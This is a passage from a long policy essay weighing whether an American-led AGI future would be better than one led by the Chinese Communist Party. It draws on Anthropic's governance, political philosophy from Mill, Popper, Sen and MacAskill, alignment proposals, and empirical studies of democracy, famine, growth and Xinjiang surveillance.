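Amodei's warning about AI companies applies to his own company, Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, an October 2026 Fortune article, describes its ownership. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees cannot directly own Anthropic stock. A single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders will have almost no control.

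That independence could make Anthropic better at resisting a president. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic presented evidence in its lawsuit that the ban could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Ordinary shareholders facing such losses might have told it to give in. But the founders could also use their independence to do something much worse than refuse a contract. If they did, the public would have to rely on the trust to replace the board, on employees to speak up and on the government to step in. On the controller reading, a good deal of premise 2 therefore depends on the character of seven unelected people.

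### Would elections, companies or Amodei's limits stop him?

Defenders of the argument can reply that Trump's term will end and another president may restore what he weakened. V-Dem's report describes recent recoveries in Poland and Brazil, which both became more democratic after voters replaced their governments, though Poland has still not returned to its 2015 level. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free ever since. It would be sensible to bet that America will be freer than China in 50 years.

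Premise 1 makes it hard to rely on elections to correct a bad government. If a lead of a year or two in AGI decides who has lasting influence, the government that matters is the one in office during that time. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, before the next president takes office. People who think, as Ding does, that AI will take decades to change the world can rely on elections, but they also have less reason to care who gets AGI first.

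Elections don't help much against the president in the test case either. He has already lost one, and the outcome depends on whether anybody can make him leave.

A better reply is that American developers are independent of their government. Anthropic publicly refused its government's demand and stayed in business. According to Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did a group of 149 former judges. Chinese developers could hardly do the same, because they need the state's approval before they can launch a chatbot. This difference gives some support to the institutional reading.

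However, the president needs only one willing supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power". Competition between companies makes it harder for one of them to take over the country, but it also lets a government choose the most obedient model. The president might not need a supplier if the government already has a capable model on its own computers, or if his staff can retrain an open-weight one.

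Amodei would rule out some uses of AI completely. According to The Decoder, his January 2026 essay names four tools that autocrats could use against their own people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and an AI strategist that he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He wants democracies never to use such surveillance or propaganda on their own populations. He finds the weapons and the strategist more complicated. The Decoder reports that his main worry about them is too few "fingers on the button", meaning that too few people would have to agree before someone used them.

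The two absolute limits, on mass surveillance and propaganda, would stop some of what the president wants. He couldn't use AI to flood the country with tailored messages about a stolen election, or to search everyone's private lives for opponents. But the limits don't cover drafting legal pretexts or working out which officials will give in to pressure. These tasks are more like work for the virtual Bismarck, which Amodei doesn't rule out. A ban on helping anyone hold on to power unlawfully, as Davidson and colleagues propose, would cover these uses much better.

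A disputed count would still be a problem for such a ban. If two courts disagree about the count, a model that refuses to help the president seems to be choosing the winner. The model could avoid this by refusing to help either candidate until the dispute was over. Each candidate would then need help from officials, lawyers and police, who could refuse, as they did in 2020.

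## Why liberal values are thought to lead to good outcomes

An American AGI that served liberal values would be good for humanity only if those values are better than the CCP's, as premise 3 claims. Andreessen and Altman mostly assume this. The arguments for it come from political philosophy, and some long predate computers.

### Mill on being wrong

John Stuart Mill (1859) argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should silence an opinion, because the people who want to silence it might be wrong. Whole societies, as readily as individuals, have often felt certain of things that later generations found absurd. Most people also get their convictions from where they were born. Mill says the same causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. But people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. They need both, because the meaning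 of facts is rarely clear without discussion. A government that bans an opinion therefore loses one of the few ways it had of finding out that it was wrong.

Mill considers the objection that governments set taxes and fight wars that may turn out to be mistakes, and nobody thinks they should do nothing instead, so they should also be able to ban a doctrine they sincerely believe to be dangerous. He answers that we can reasonably act on a belief when everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has managed to. A government that bans criticism of its belief no longer has that reason for confidence.

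This is a good reply when the danger is that people will believe something false, but a weaker one when the information itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a pathogen. Mill did accept some limits on speech. He would let a newspaper say that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow the authorities to punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

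Mill makes a similar argument about how people live. A man can't get a coat that fits unless it's made to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill thinks a life that suits him is even harder to find. He therefore wants people to try different "experiments of living", as long as they don't harm others, so that everyone can see how the experiments turn out.

Mill also values choosing for its own sake. He imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and he thinks replacing even imperfect people with them would be a considerable loss. An AGI that always picked the right career and spouse for you would give you a better life in some ways, but in his view it would also leave your judgement weak from lack of use.

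### Popper on removing bad governments

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the Austrian philosopher Karl Popper asked how to organise institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. He thought political philosophers since Plato had been asking the wrong question, namely who should rule. In an article reprinted in The Economist's *From the archives*, he complains that Marx was still asking it, with workers and capitalists as the candidates.

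Most people who make the "Western values" argument are still asking Plato's question of who should rule. Altman, for example, describes two futures, one in which democracies control AI and one in which authoritarian states do. Popper would ask what happens when whoever controls it makes a serious mistake.

Karl Popper's argument assumes that every method of choosing rulers will sometimes produce bad ones. Policies have unintended effects, and the people who suffer from them usually notice before the government does. If voters can dismiss a government peacefully, it has a reason to listen to them, and if it doesn't, they can try another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects this with his view that science also advances through criticism. He wanted governments to make "a great many small improvements" (quoted in the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who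 warned against rising authoritarianism*) because when a small reform goes wrong, it is easier to see why and to undo it.

Popper admitted that democratic institutions don't guarantee wise policies, but he argued that over many decisions they help a country correct its mistakes. A country that makes ten bad choices and reverses six is better off than one that makes eight and reverses none.

But voters can also use a peaceful election to bring in people who never intend to hold another. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* considers the case where the politicians who lose office are the ones who believe in democracy. Popper's answer, quoted in *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), is that a democratic constitution should exclude only legal changes that would endanger its democratic character. Judges and officials must still be willing and able to enforce that limit.

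Popper also assumed that a country would survive its mistakes and get to vote again. Building a superintelligence would be a far larger change than the small improvements he favored, so his argument supports pacing at least as well as it supports an American lead.

### Sen on people who can complain

Mill observed that wherever one class dominates, much of the country's morality comes from that class's interests. His examples include Spartans and helots, planters and slaves, and men and women. The dominant class may sincerely come to believe that the arrangement is right, so even well-meaning rulers are poor judges of what they owe to people who have no say.

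In the best-known example, the economist Amartya Sen says in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Governments can prevent famines fairly easily, for example by creating jobs so that the poorest people can afford food, and elections and hostile newspapers give them a reason to do so. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61. The government kept the policies responsible in place for three years, with no opposition party or free newspaper to attack them.

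Sen thinks democracy has two other benefits. Taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and people discover what they want partly by discussing it. In the Indian state of Kerala, where female literacy was high, people came to prefer smaller families after much public discussion. Without coercion, the fertility rate fell to 1.7, slightly lower than China's 1.9.

The weakness of this argument is that it applies only to those with political influence. Sen's own list of famines includes those in Ireland and India under British rule. Britain had a parliament and a lively press, but the people who starved had almost no influence over the government that ruled them. Animals have no political influence at all. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that chickens can't organise or go on strike, and that engineers could design digital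 minds that never complain, even if their servitude was bad for them.

The usual reply is that other people can speak for those who can't speak for themselves, as white abolitionists did for slaves. They are free to do so in a liberal society, but they still have to persuade a majority that benefits from the status quo.

### Slavery, empire and factory farming

Mill spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India. *On Liberty* exempts societies he considered backward from its principles, and calls despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improves them. He recognized that planters' morality served their own interests, but he didn't apply the same point to the Company.

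Defenders of liberal societies reply that these societies also produced the movements against their own worst practices. American abolitionists used petitions, lectures and newspapers, including one edited by Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery. Slavery lasted longest in the Southern states, where people were least free to argue against it because circulating abolitionist writings was a crime. After Britain gave up its own slave trade, it pressed other countries to give up theirs. Indian nationalists cited liberal principles in their arguments against British rule.

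There is a lot of truth in this, but autocrats have also ended terrible institutions. Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million Russian serfs by decree in 1861, a few weeks before the American Civil War began. The United States freed about four million slaves only after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The tsar did better by Popper's standard of correcting mistakes without bloodshed. A defender of liberal institutions can answer that the serfs had no peaceful way to make the tsar act, so they were lucky that he did, and that his son reversed several of his other reforms. Still, liberal institutions can take a very long time to correct even an enormous wrong.

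The defence is weakest for factory farming. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and that by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Liberal democracy spread to much of the world over the same period. Campaigners are free to publish criticism of factory farming, but so far they have mostly failed to change it.

### Moral truths nobody has found yet

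If someone as thoughtful as Mill could be so wrong about empire, we are probably making moral mistakes that we haven't noticed. The philosopher William MacAskill uses this point to argue for pluralism. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he supports a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and takes its time to work out what a good future would be.

The argument is roughly that we probably don't yet know what is best, and that better moral ideas usually begin with a few people who seem strange to everyone else. A plural society gives those people a better chance of being heard. So if AI makes it possible to lock in a set of values, it is much better to reach that point with many moral views still competing than with a single official one.

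MacAskill's own later work contains the most serious objection. *Convergence and Compromise*, part of his series *Better Futures* (2025), argues that most people probably won't converge on the right moral view even under good conditions. The spread of liberal values may have been an accident. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, modern values might be less individualistic, and we would probably think of that as progress. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped industrial economies grow. In that case, the trend could stop once AGI makes human labour economically worthless.

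They also think we can predict little about the future from today's moral agreement. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after walking 10 metres in any direction, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. People with superintelligent advisers could reflect for the equivalent of millions of years and end up wanting completely different things.

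Even so, MacAskill has become more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5% to 10%. The essay's main reason for hope is trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

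Trade of this kind requires only that some people find the right view and have something to bargain with. The essay considers fractions as small as one in a million, which would be about 8,000 people if power were spread evenly over today's population. Under a dictator, the outcome would depend on whether one person found the right view and cared about it. A surprising number of the essay's draft readers thought a global dictator could well do both, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think anyone should count on it.

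So the long-run argument still favours a plural society, even if free discussion doesn't lead most people to the truth. But it favours spreading power widely, so it might not support a world in which America had overwhelming power over everyone else.

### If no values are better than others

A moral relativist would reject premise 3. On this view, values are right or wrong only relative to a culture or a person, so nobody can say that liberal values are better than the CCP's, or the reverse. The relativist also can't criticise American arrogance on neutral grounds, because "you should respect other cultures" is itself a moral claim.

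It also has trouble deciding whose values count as a culture's own. The dissident Liu Xiaobo was as Chinese as Xi Jinping.

A weaker version of premise 3 is compatible with relativism. On this version, an AI with liberal values would be better by the standards of most of the people it affects. This is close to Sen's definition of a universal value as one that people anywhere may have reason to see as valuable, even if not everyone accepts it already.

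### Asian values, meritocracy and tianxia

Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, most famously denied that liberal values are universal. He held that East Asian societies put family and social order ahead of the individual, and that people can enjoy their freedom only in an orderly society. In a 1994 interview, he cited guns, drugs and violent crime in America, which also worried many Americans, as signs of what happens when individual rights go too far.

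Sen replies that Asia contains about 60% of humanity and has never had a single set of values. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for religious tolerance in the third century BC. When a disciple asked Confucius how to serve a prince, he answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." In the 1970s, poor Indians voted out a government that had suspended their rights. The West has not always valued freedom either, as the writings of Plato and Aquinas show. In a 1997 lecture published by the Carnegie Council, Sen quotes Thomas Paine's complaint that Europe regarded freedom as "a stranger".

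This is a convincing answer to the claim that Asians can't value freedom, but it is less effective against the view that order sometimes matters more, because people from any culture could hold that view.

Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has spent much of his career in China, offers a more developed alternative in *The China Model* (2015). He argues that governing is difficult, that many voters know little about it, and that elections leave out foreigners and future generations, who can't vote. He would choose top leaders by examinations and their record in lower offices, keep elections at the local level, and try out policies at the levels in between. He presents this as an ideal that China only partly meets, and he worries about corruption. AI makes his argument look stronger in some ways, because governing AI takes expert knowledge and concern for people who aren't born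 yet.

Popper would object that Bell carefully addresses how to choose good leaders, when the more important question is how to remove bad ones. Even a good selection process will sometimes choose badly. In 2018, China abolished its two-term limit for presidents, and its citizens had no vote on the change.

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang objects that liberal democracy and Bell's meritocracy are both ways of governing a single country. He revives the idea of tianxia, or "all under heaven", which he traces to the Zhou dynasty about 3,000 years ago. He wants a political order that includes the whole world, with no outsiders, and in which a country can gain only if others gain too. William Callahan, a scholar of Chinese politics, suspects that such an order would in practice be a hierarchy with China at the top.

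Even so, Zhao has found a gap in the "Western values" argument. An American president answers to voters in a country with about 4% of the world's population, and Mill and Popper don't explain why the president would look after people elsewhere.

### Liberal opinions and liberal procedures

If someone had built a superintelligence in 1859 and given it the opinions of one of the most enlightened liberals of the time, such as John Stuart Mill, it might still be ruling India as a despotism, supposedly for the good of the Indians.

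"Liberal values" can mean the opinions liberals currently hold about subjects such as divorce, religion or markets. It can also mean the procedures that let people change their minds and their governments, such as free speech, elections and independent courts. For example, an AI teacher that tells every pupil divorce is acceptable promotes a liberal opinion, while one that helps a pupil publish an essay against divorce protects a liberal procedure.

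The arguments from Mill and Popper support liberal procedures far more than current liberal opinions. If we might be wrong, we shouldn't build a machine that makes our current views permanent, however liberal they are. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. It asks whether people who want to program in "liberal democratic values" would like to be stuck with their first definition a million years later.

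*The Specification Trap* (2025) gives a further reason, drawn from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin thought that values such as liberty and equality conflict and can't be weighed on a common scale. An AI with a fixed formula would have to weigh them anyway, so someone would have to choose the weights more or less arbitrarily. An AGI making millions of decisions a day couldn't ask people to decide each one instead.

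Mill, Popper and Sen would consider the censorship in Chinese models more important than the everyday moral opinions those models share with American ones, because people need to be free to speak and criticize their rulers in order to correct other mistakes.

Procedures can't be completely open to revision either, because a society that votes to abolish voting may be unable to reverse that decision. To stop anyone from locking in a full set of values, we may have to lock in a few rules, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. A model that refuses to help a defeated president stay in office would be protecting a rule of this kind. But people sometimes disagree about what the rules require. Some Americans think limits on campaign spending protect democracy, while others think they violate free speech, so an AI protecting the procedures would have to take a side.

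Mill also thought that Europe had progressed because its nations and classes were so different from one another. Each would have liked to force the others onto its own path, but none had succeeded for long. He believed that China, by contrast, had stood still for thousands of years because everyone followed the same maxims. He was badly wrong about Chinese history, but his explanation of Europe's progress is a reason not to want a single country to win. A country with sole use of a superintelligence might be able to force the others onto its own path for good. Andreessen hopes that Western AI will dominate the world, including China, but that dominance would then threaten the diversity that Mill valued.

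### Letting everyone choose

Some people have looked for a way to align a superintelligence without choosing any one culture's values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would take into account that he wants the diamond. Yudkowsky's AI would do something similar for everybody, on moral questions as well as factual ones, and would act only where people's improved wishes agreed. In his sketch, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need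 much more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent a bad one.

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no reason to fight over who builds the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes, and who ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore any instruction to implement the Qur'an. The best they could do is tell him to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would think if he knew more, and include everyone else in the calculation. Yudkowsky thinks he should give them the same advice. If Washington and Beijing both followed it, and each believed that the other would, neither would have much reason to build the AI first.

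Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) complained that this ignores the politics of designing AI. A commenter on Arbital argues that giving every living person equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they would still have something to fight for. Great wealth for everyone might make up for this if people only wanted comfortable lives, but many also care about what happens in the world. For example, the CCP's leaders want to rule China, and making them billionaires wouldn't change that.

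The plan is also far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, according to Arbital, so governments couldn't adopt it now as an alternative.

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is not neutral. It counts each living person equally and treats individuals as the source of authority, where others might prefer families, parties or scripture. It also assumes that more knowledge and reflection improve what people want. These are recognisably liberal ideas, and Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". But the result could be thoroughly illiberal if that was what people wanted after reflection.

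In one respect, the plan is less liberal than an ordinary election, because the machine predicts what people would decide instead of letting them decide. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes an AI that represents many views from one that lets many people frame the question, revise the answer and appeal against it. Yudkowsky's AI would be the first kind. It would reverse course if it predicted that people would object, but it would still be relying on its own prediction. Sen would probably add that people form their values by arguing with each other, and that a simulation might get this process wrong.

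Arbital also considers what to do if most people were selfish even after reflection and would happily mistreat artificial minds. It suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto the result. That might prevent a disaster, but if the contributors were mostly Californians, it would again matter a great deal who built the AI.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, takes a more modest approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He finds problems with each of several things an AI could be aligned with, including people's instructions, behaviour and well-being. For example, people sometimes want things that harm them, and those who have had hard lives may have learned to want too little. He concludes that an AI should follow moral principles, and that the task is to choose them in a way that is fair to people who reasonably disagree,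 without first finding the true moral theory.

He suggests three ways to do this. We could look for principles that most cultures already share, perhaps based on human rights. We could ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their position in society, a test devised by the American philosopher John Rawls. Or we could combine people's actual views through something like voting. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which builds on his work, adds that the principles might vary somewhat with local customs.

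Gabriel's approach depends heavily on the words "fair" and "reasonably". Someone who believes heretics should have no say will not accept a procedure that gives them an equal say. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Rawls's argument that a system can't be neutral in its procedures, aims and effects at once, and Joseph Raz's view that neutrality comes in degrees. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) allows that a neutral justification may be possible, but only for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

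Both proposals are therefore liberal, though they ask people to accept much less than the full set of Western opinions. A devout Muslim in Jakarta and an atheist in Shanghai could agree to have an equal say without agreeing about God. The CCP would find an equal say hard to accept, since it doesn't allow anyone to compete with it for power. The US government might not like it either, because China's population as a whole would have about four times as much say as America's.

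## What the record of democracies shows

Mill, Popper and Sen give reasons to expect that people who can criticise and dismiss their rulers will be better off. Researchers have tested this against the record of famines, incomes, life expectancy and mass killings. The results mostly favour democracy, though often by less than its admirers suppose. China is a huge exception to some of these findings.

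It is hard to tell how much democracy itself improves people's lives, because countries don't get their governments at random. Rich and healthy countries are more often democracies, but wealth may make democracy easier to keep, or something else, such as a long tradition of competent administration, may produce both wealth and democracy.

### Famine

Sen's claim that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press is slightly too strong. In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) studied 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000 and found 35 famines with recorded deaths, nine of them in democracies. The worst of these nine killed about 250,000 people in Sudan in 1988, under an elected government that was fighting a civil war. Famines killed an average of about 43,000 people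 in democracies and about 82,000 in autocracies. Plümper and Neumayer still found fewer deaths in more democratic countries after controlling for income, civil war, rainfall and population.

Even India's record is worse than Sen suggests. He says democracy prevented a famine during the drought of 1966–67 in the state of Bihar, but unreliable official figures suggest between 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths. The central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was, and the state government wouldn't declare a famine before an election. Much of the relief was American grain. Still, the higher figure is about 0.35% of Bihar's population, whereas the Chinese famine of 1958–61 killed more than 4% of China's.

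The World Peace Foundation counts 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen happened in closed autocracies, eight in countries with unfree elections, one in an electoral democracy (Nigeria in 2016) and none in liberal democracies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Africa has had few liberal democracies and 17 of the 22 famines occurred during conflicts. The result also depends heavily on how researchers classify governments. In *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, Rubin describes a famine in a country with competing parties and a free press, and blames it mainly on the government's worsening relations with foreign donors.

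The best evidence on why democracies do better comes from comparing states within India. Besley and Burgess's *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* compared 16 states between 1958 and 1992. All had elections and the same national constitution, but some had many more newspaper readers than others. When food production fell by 10%, a state with average newspaper circulation distributed about 1% more food, while one with higher circulation (at the 75th percentile) distributed 2.3% more. Only local-language newspapers made a difference, not those in English or Hindi, which makes it less likely that circulation was just a sign of a better-educated state. Governments also responded more to crop failures where turnout was high and elections were close.

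### Growth

In 1999, Sen thought it quite plausible that there was no clear relation between democracy and economic growth in either direction. The most influential study since then, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), estimates that 25 years after a country becomes a democracy, its income per person is about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. The study uses data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counts 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it.

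They tried three ways of separating cause from correlation. The simplest was to compare each country with its own past, which removes lasting differences such as geography. But economies tend to shrink just before a dictatorship falls, so some of the recovery would have happened anyway. They therefore also adjusted for each country's income in the preceding years. Finally, they compared new democracies with dictatorships whose incomes had recently followed a similar path, and found a gain of 20% to 25%.

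Both methods would fail if something unmeasured, such as an able new generation of politicians, caused both democracy and growth. The third method therefore uses the fact that democracy spreads through regions in waves. A country whose neighbours have just democratised is more likely to do so itself, for reasons that may have little to do with its own economic prospects. This method gave a gain of about 25%. But a wave can also bring other changes that affect growth. When Eastern Europe democratised, it also gained better access to Western markets. Acemoglu's team tried to remove such regional effects, but nobody can be sure they removed them all.

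Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, reanalysed the data and allowed democracy's effect to differ by country. The average gain fell to about 10%. Leaving out 3% to 7% of the observations also made the result from regional waves statistically insignificant, whereas Eberhardt's smaller estimate held until about a third were removed. In contrast, *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) found that correcting for statistical biases raised the estimated gains from two standard methods, from 16% and 21% to about 25% or 26%. So democracy probably did raise incomes over this period, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

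Democracy's benefit to growth may not have continued into this century. *Curse of Democracy* (2021) uses five methods similar in spirit to the regional waves and concludes that democracy has slowed growth since 2001 by reducing investment and trade. Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, finds the same pattern in satellite measurements of light at night, which are harder for dictators to exaggerate than GDP. Narita blames populism and protectionism in democracies. The blogger Shiota (2022), in *Does democracy cause slower economic growth in the 21st century?*, suspects that the change is due to commodity prices rather than democracy, since prices were low in the 1980s and 1990s and higher afterwards, which helped countries that depend on natural resources.

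### Health and mass killing

The evidence on adult health is somewhat better. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compares 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000, and stayed democratic, with weighted averages of 55 permanent autocracies. Each average was built to match one of the 15 countries in income, education, child mortality and other characteristics. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15 was 3% higher in the new democracies than in the matched averages, which is an extra year and a half for someone who could expect to live another 50 years. The study excludes HIV deaths because foreign donors paid for much of the treatment under both kinds of government.

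The gains were largest for problems that donors neglect and that need a working health system, such as heart disease. Bollyky's team thinks free elections are the reason. When they removed elections from their measure of democracy, its link with deaths from heart disease was no longer statistically significant. But the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is only weak evidence that elections matter more than, say, free speech. Autocracies can also do very well with outside help. Between 1996 and 2016, life expectancy rose by ten years or more in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda. At least four earlier studies also found no clear link between democracy and the deaths of infants or children.

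The difference is starkest for mass killing. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He attributed about 2 million of these deaths, mostly of foreigners, to democracies. Critics object that he averaged high and low estimates from sources of very uneven quality. In 2005 he added 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine after deciding that Mao had known what he was doing. His later totals therefore partly overlap with the evidence on famine.

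Barbara Harff's 2003 study *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* examines cause more carefully. Democracies might kill fewer people only because they have fewer civil wars, so Harff looked only at countries where a civil war or the collapse of a government had already begun. She compared the 35 crises that led to genocide or political mass murder with the 91 that didn't. After accounting for other risks, such as earlier mass killings, she found that the odds of such killing were about three and a half times as high under autocracies.

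Elections protect voters, sometimes even when those voters are taking other people's land. The sociologist Michael Mann points out in *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005) that self-governing settlers committed some of the worst killings of native peoples. In the 1850s California's elected legislature paid for militias that hunted Native Americans, who couldn't vote.

### China

According to the World Bank, nearly 800 million people in China rose out of extreme poverty in the four decades after 1978, about three-quarters of the global reduction. The economy grew by more than 9% a year. Income per person was slightly higher in India than in China in 1990, but by 2023 China's was about five times India's. Chinese life expectancy has risen from about 44 in 1950 to about 78, and much of that gain came before 1980, when China was still very poor.

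Sen himself, with the economist Jean Drèze, calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's higher ordinary death rate led to about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's great famine had caused. Indian newspapers were good at exposing famines, but they rarely reported routine deaths, such as those of children from diarrhoea.

Defenders of democracy can answer that China grew so fast partly because Mao had kept it so poor, and that the growth began when the CCP let farmers sell some of their crops and let people start businesses. According to Bollyky's team, life expectancy in China between 1980 and 2000 was also lower than the country's level of development would predict. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich too and are now democracies, though much of their fastest growth came under dictators. China's record is still just as impressive to someone whose parents went hungry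 and whose children go to university.

China's growth shows that a one-party state can make people much richer. But it is a poor guide to what a country choosing a government should expect, because most dictatorships are not like China, and nobody knows how a democratic China would have done. Averages across countries are a better guide. An average gain of 20% from democracy over 25 years is only about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, which is small next to the gap between China's growth and India's. Democracy can raise growth on average even though China grew faster than India, because many other things affect growth.

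The averages include China, which is in the group of lasting autocracies that Eberhardt compares with the new democracies. But such studies typically give every country equal weight, so China counts no more than Laos. Weighting by population would make the recent economic record of autocracies look much better, but it would also give more weight to the 30 million people who starved in China.

Autocracies also vary more than democracies do, which averages don't show. They include Singapore and China since 1978, but also North Korea and China under Mao. If AGI could lock in a government, the worst cases should count for more than they do in these studies, since people might never get the chance to replace a leader like Mao with a better one.

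### How much carries over to AGI

This evidence is about institutions, not an AI's values. A dictatorship with a chatbot that praises free speech would still not have free elections or a free press. The record therefore supports premise 3 only to the extent that liberal values keep liberal institutions working, and it applies to a world with AGI only if the reasons those institutions worked still hold.

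One of those reasons, rulers' need for healthy, educated workers, disappears almost by definition with AGI. That need probably explains much of China's success since 1978, because a party that wanted growth needed hundreds of millions of productive workers. China's success is the best evidence against democracy's advantage, but it is therefore also among the evidence least applicable to a world with AGI. CCP leaders would no longer need people to prosper, though they might still want them to out of conviction or national pride.

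Elections could work even if rulers did not depend on people's cooperation. People without jobs have the same vote as everyone else, and pensioners in rich democracies do well out of government budgets though most no longer work, partly because workers expect to be old one day. But a ruler who no longer needs people's cooperation may not obey the result of an election.

Oil money is a rough comparison, since it also makes governments less dependent on their people. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saved much of the income for the public. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship, and its ruling family became extremely rich while most people stayed poor. If AGI is similar, the institutions a country has when the money arrives will matter a great deal. But the comparison is limited, because AGI could also replace soldiers, judges and journalists, which oil never did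 in Norway.

AI could strengthen or weaken the press. With it, a newspaper with two reporters could check the records of every government grain store. But a government could also use it to surround one true report with a thousand plausible false ones, or could control the assistant that people ask for the news.

AI could remove one of democracy's advantages, its better supply of information. During the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that caused China's famine, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain that people needed to eat. Market prices and independent newspapers reveal shortages that officials would rather hide. An AGI with satellite images and payment records could give a dictator much of this information, unless someone had trained it to avoid bad news. Dictators would then make fewer mistakes out of ignorance, though they could still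 choose to let people starve.

### A famine under a government with AGI

Suppose the rains fail in a poor district of a present-day democracy. A local newspaper reports that people are dying, readers elsewhere get angry, and the government sends food because it fears losing the next election. In Besley and Burgess's model of this response, hungry people can see for themselves whether help has come, but people who aren't hungry this year and might be next time depend much more on the press.

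If the government fully controlled an AGI, it would learn of the crop failure from satellites weeks before the newspaper did, which would be an improvement. But it could also tell every voter outside the district, in a conversation tailored to each one, that the food had already arrived. The hungry people would know this was false, but they are a minority, and the government could win without them. If they stopped work, machines could replace them. Even if the newspaper were still free to publish and the votes were counted honestly, the government would have lost most of its reasons to act.

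Relief would also be much cheaper, because AGI could make food abundant and organise its delivery. A government that cared even slightly about the district would probably feed it. But cheap food hasn't always been enough. Plümper and Neumayer found that foreign food aid, which costs the receiving government almost nothing, reduced deaths much more in democracies than in autocracies. In North Korea in the 1990s, aid meant for hungry civilians went to officials and the army, and regions the regime considered unimportant got none.

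## How a future led by the Chinese Communist Party might compare

Premise 3 depends as much on what the CCP would do with AGI as on what America would do. The obvious evidence is how the party uses AI today. But the party might behave differently if nobody could remove it from power, and people disagree about whether it would be kinder or crueller.

### What the CCP does with AI now

The CCP has used this technology most harshly in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. Police there use a phone app linked to a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to Human Rights Watch, the platform combines data about people and flags some as potential threats, and officials send some of those flagged to "political education" camps. When Human Rights Watch investigated, credible estimates were that up to one million people were in the camps.

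Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture, Aksu, all of whom had apparently been flagged by a big data policing platform. According to South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*, the reasons for flagging people included lawful, everyday things such as travel and personal relationships. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch calls predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression. If she is right, more accurate AI wouldn't have saved many of these people from detention, because the officials weren't trying very hard to tell the innocent from the guilty.

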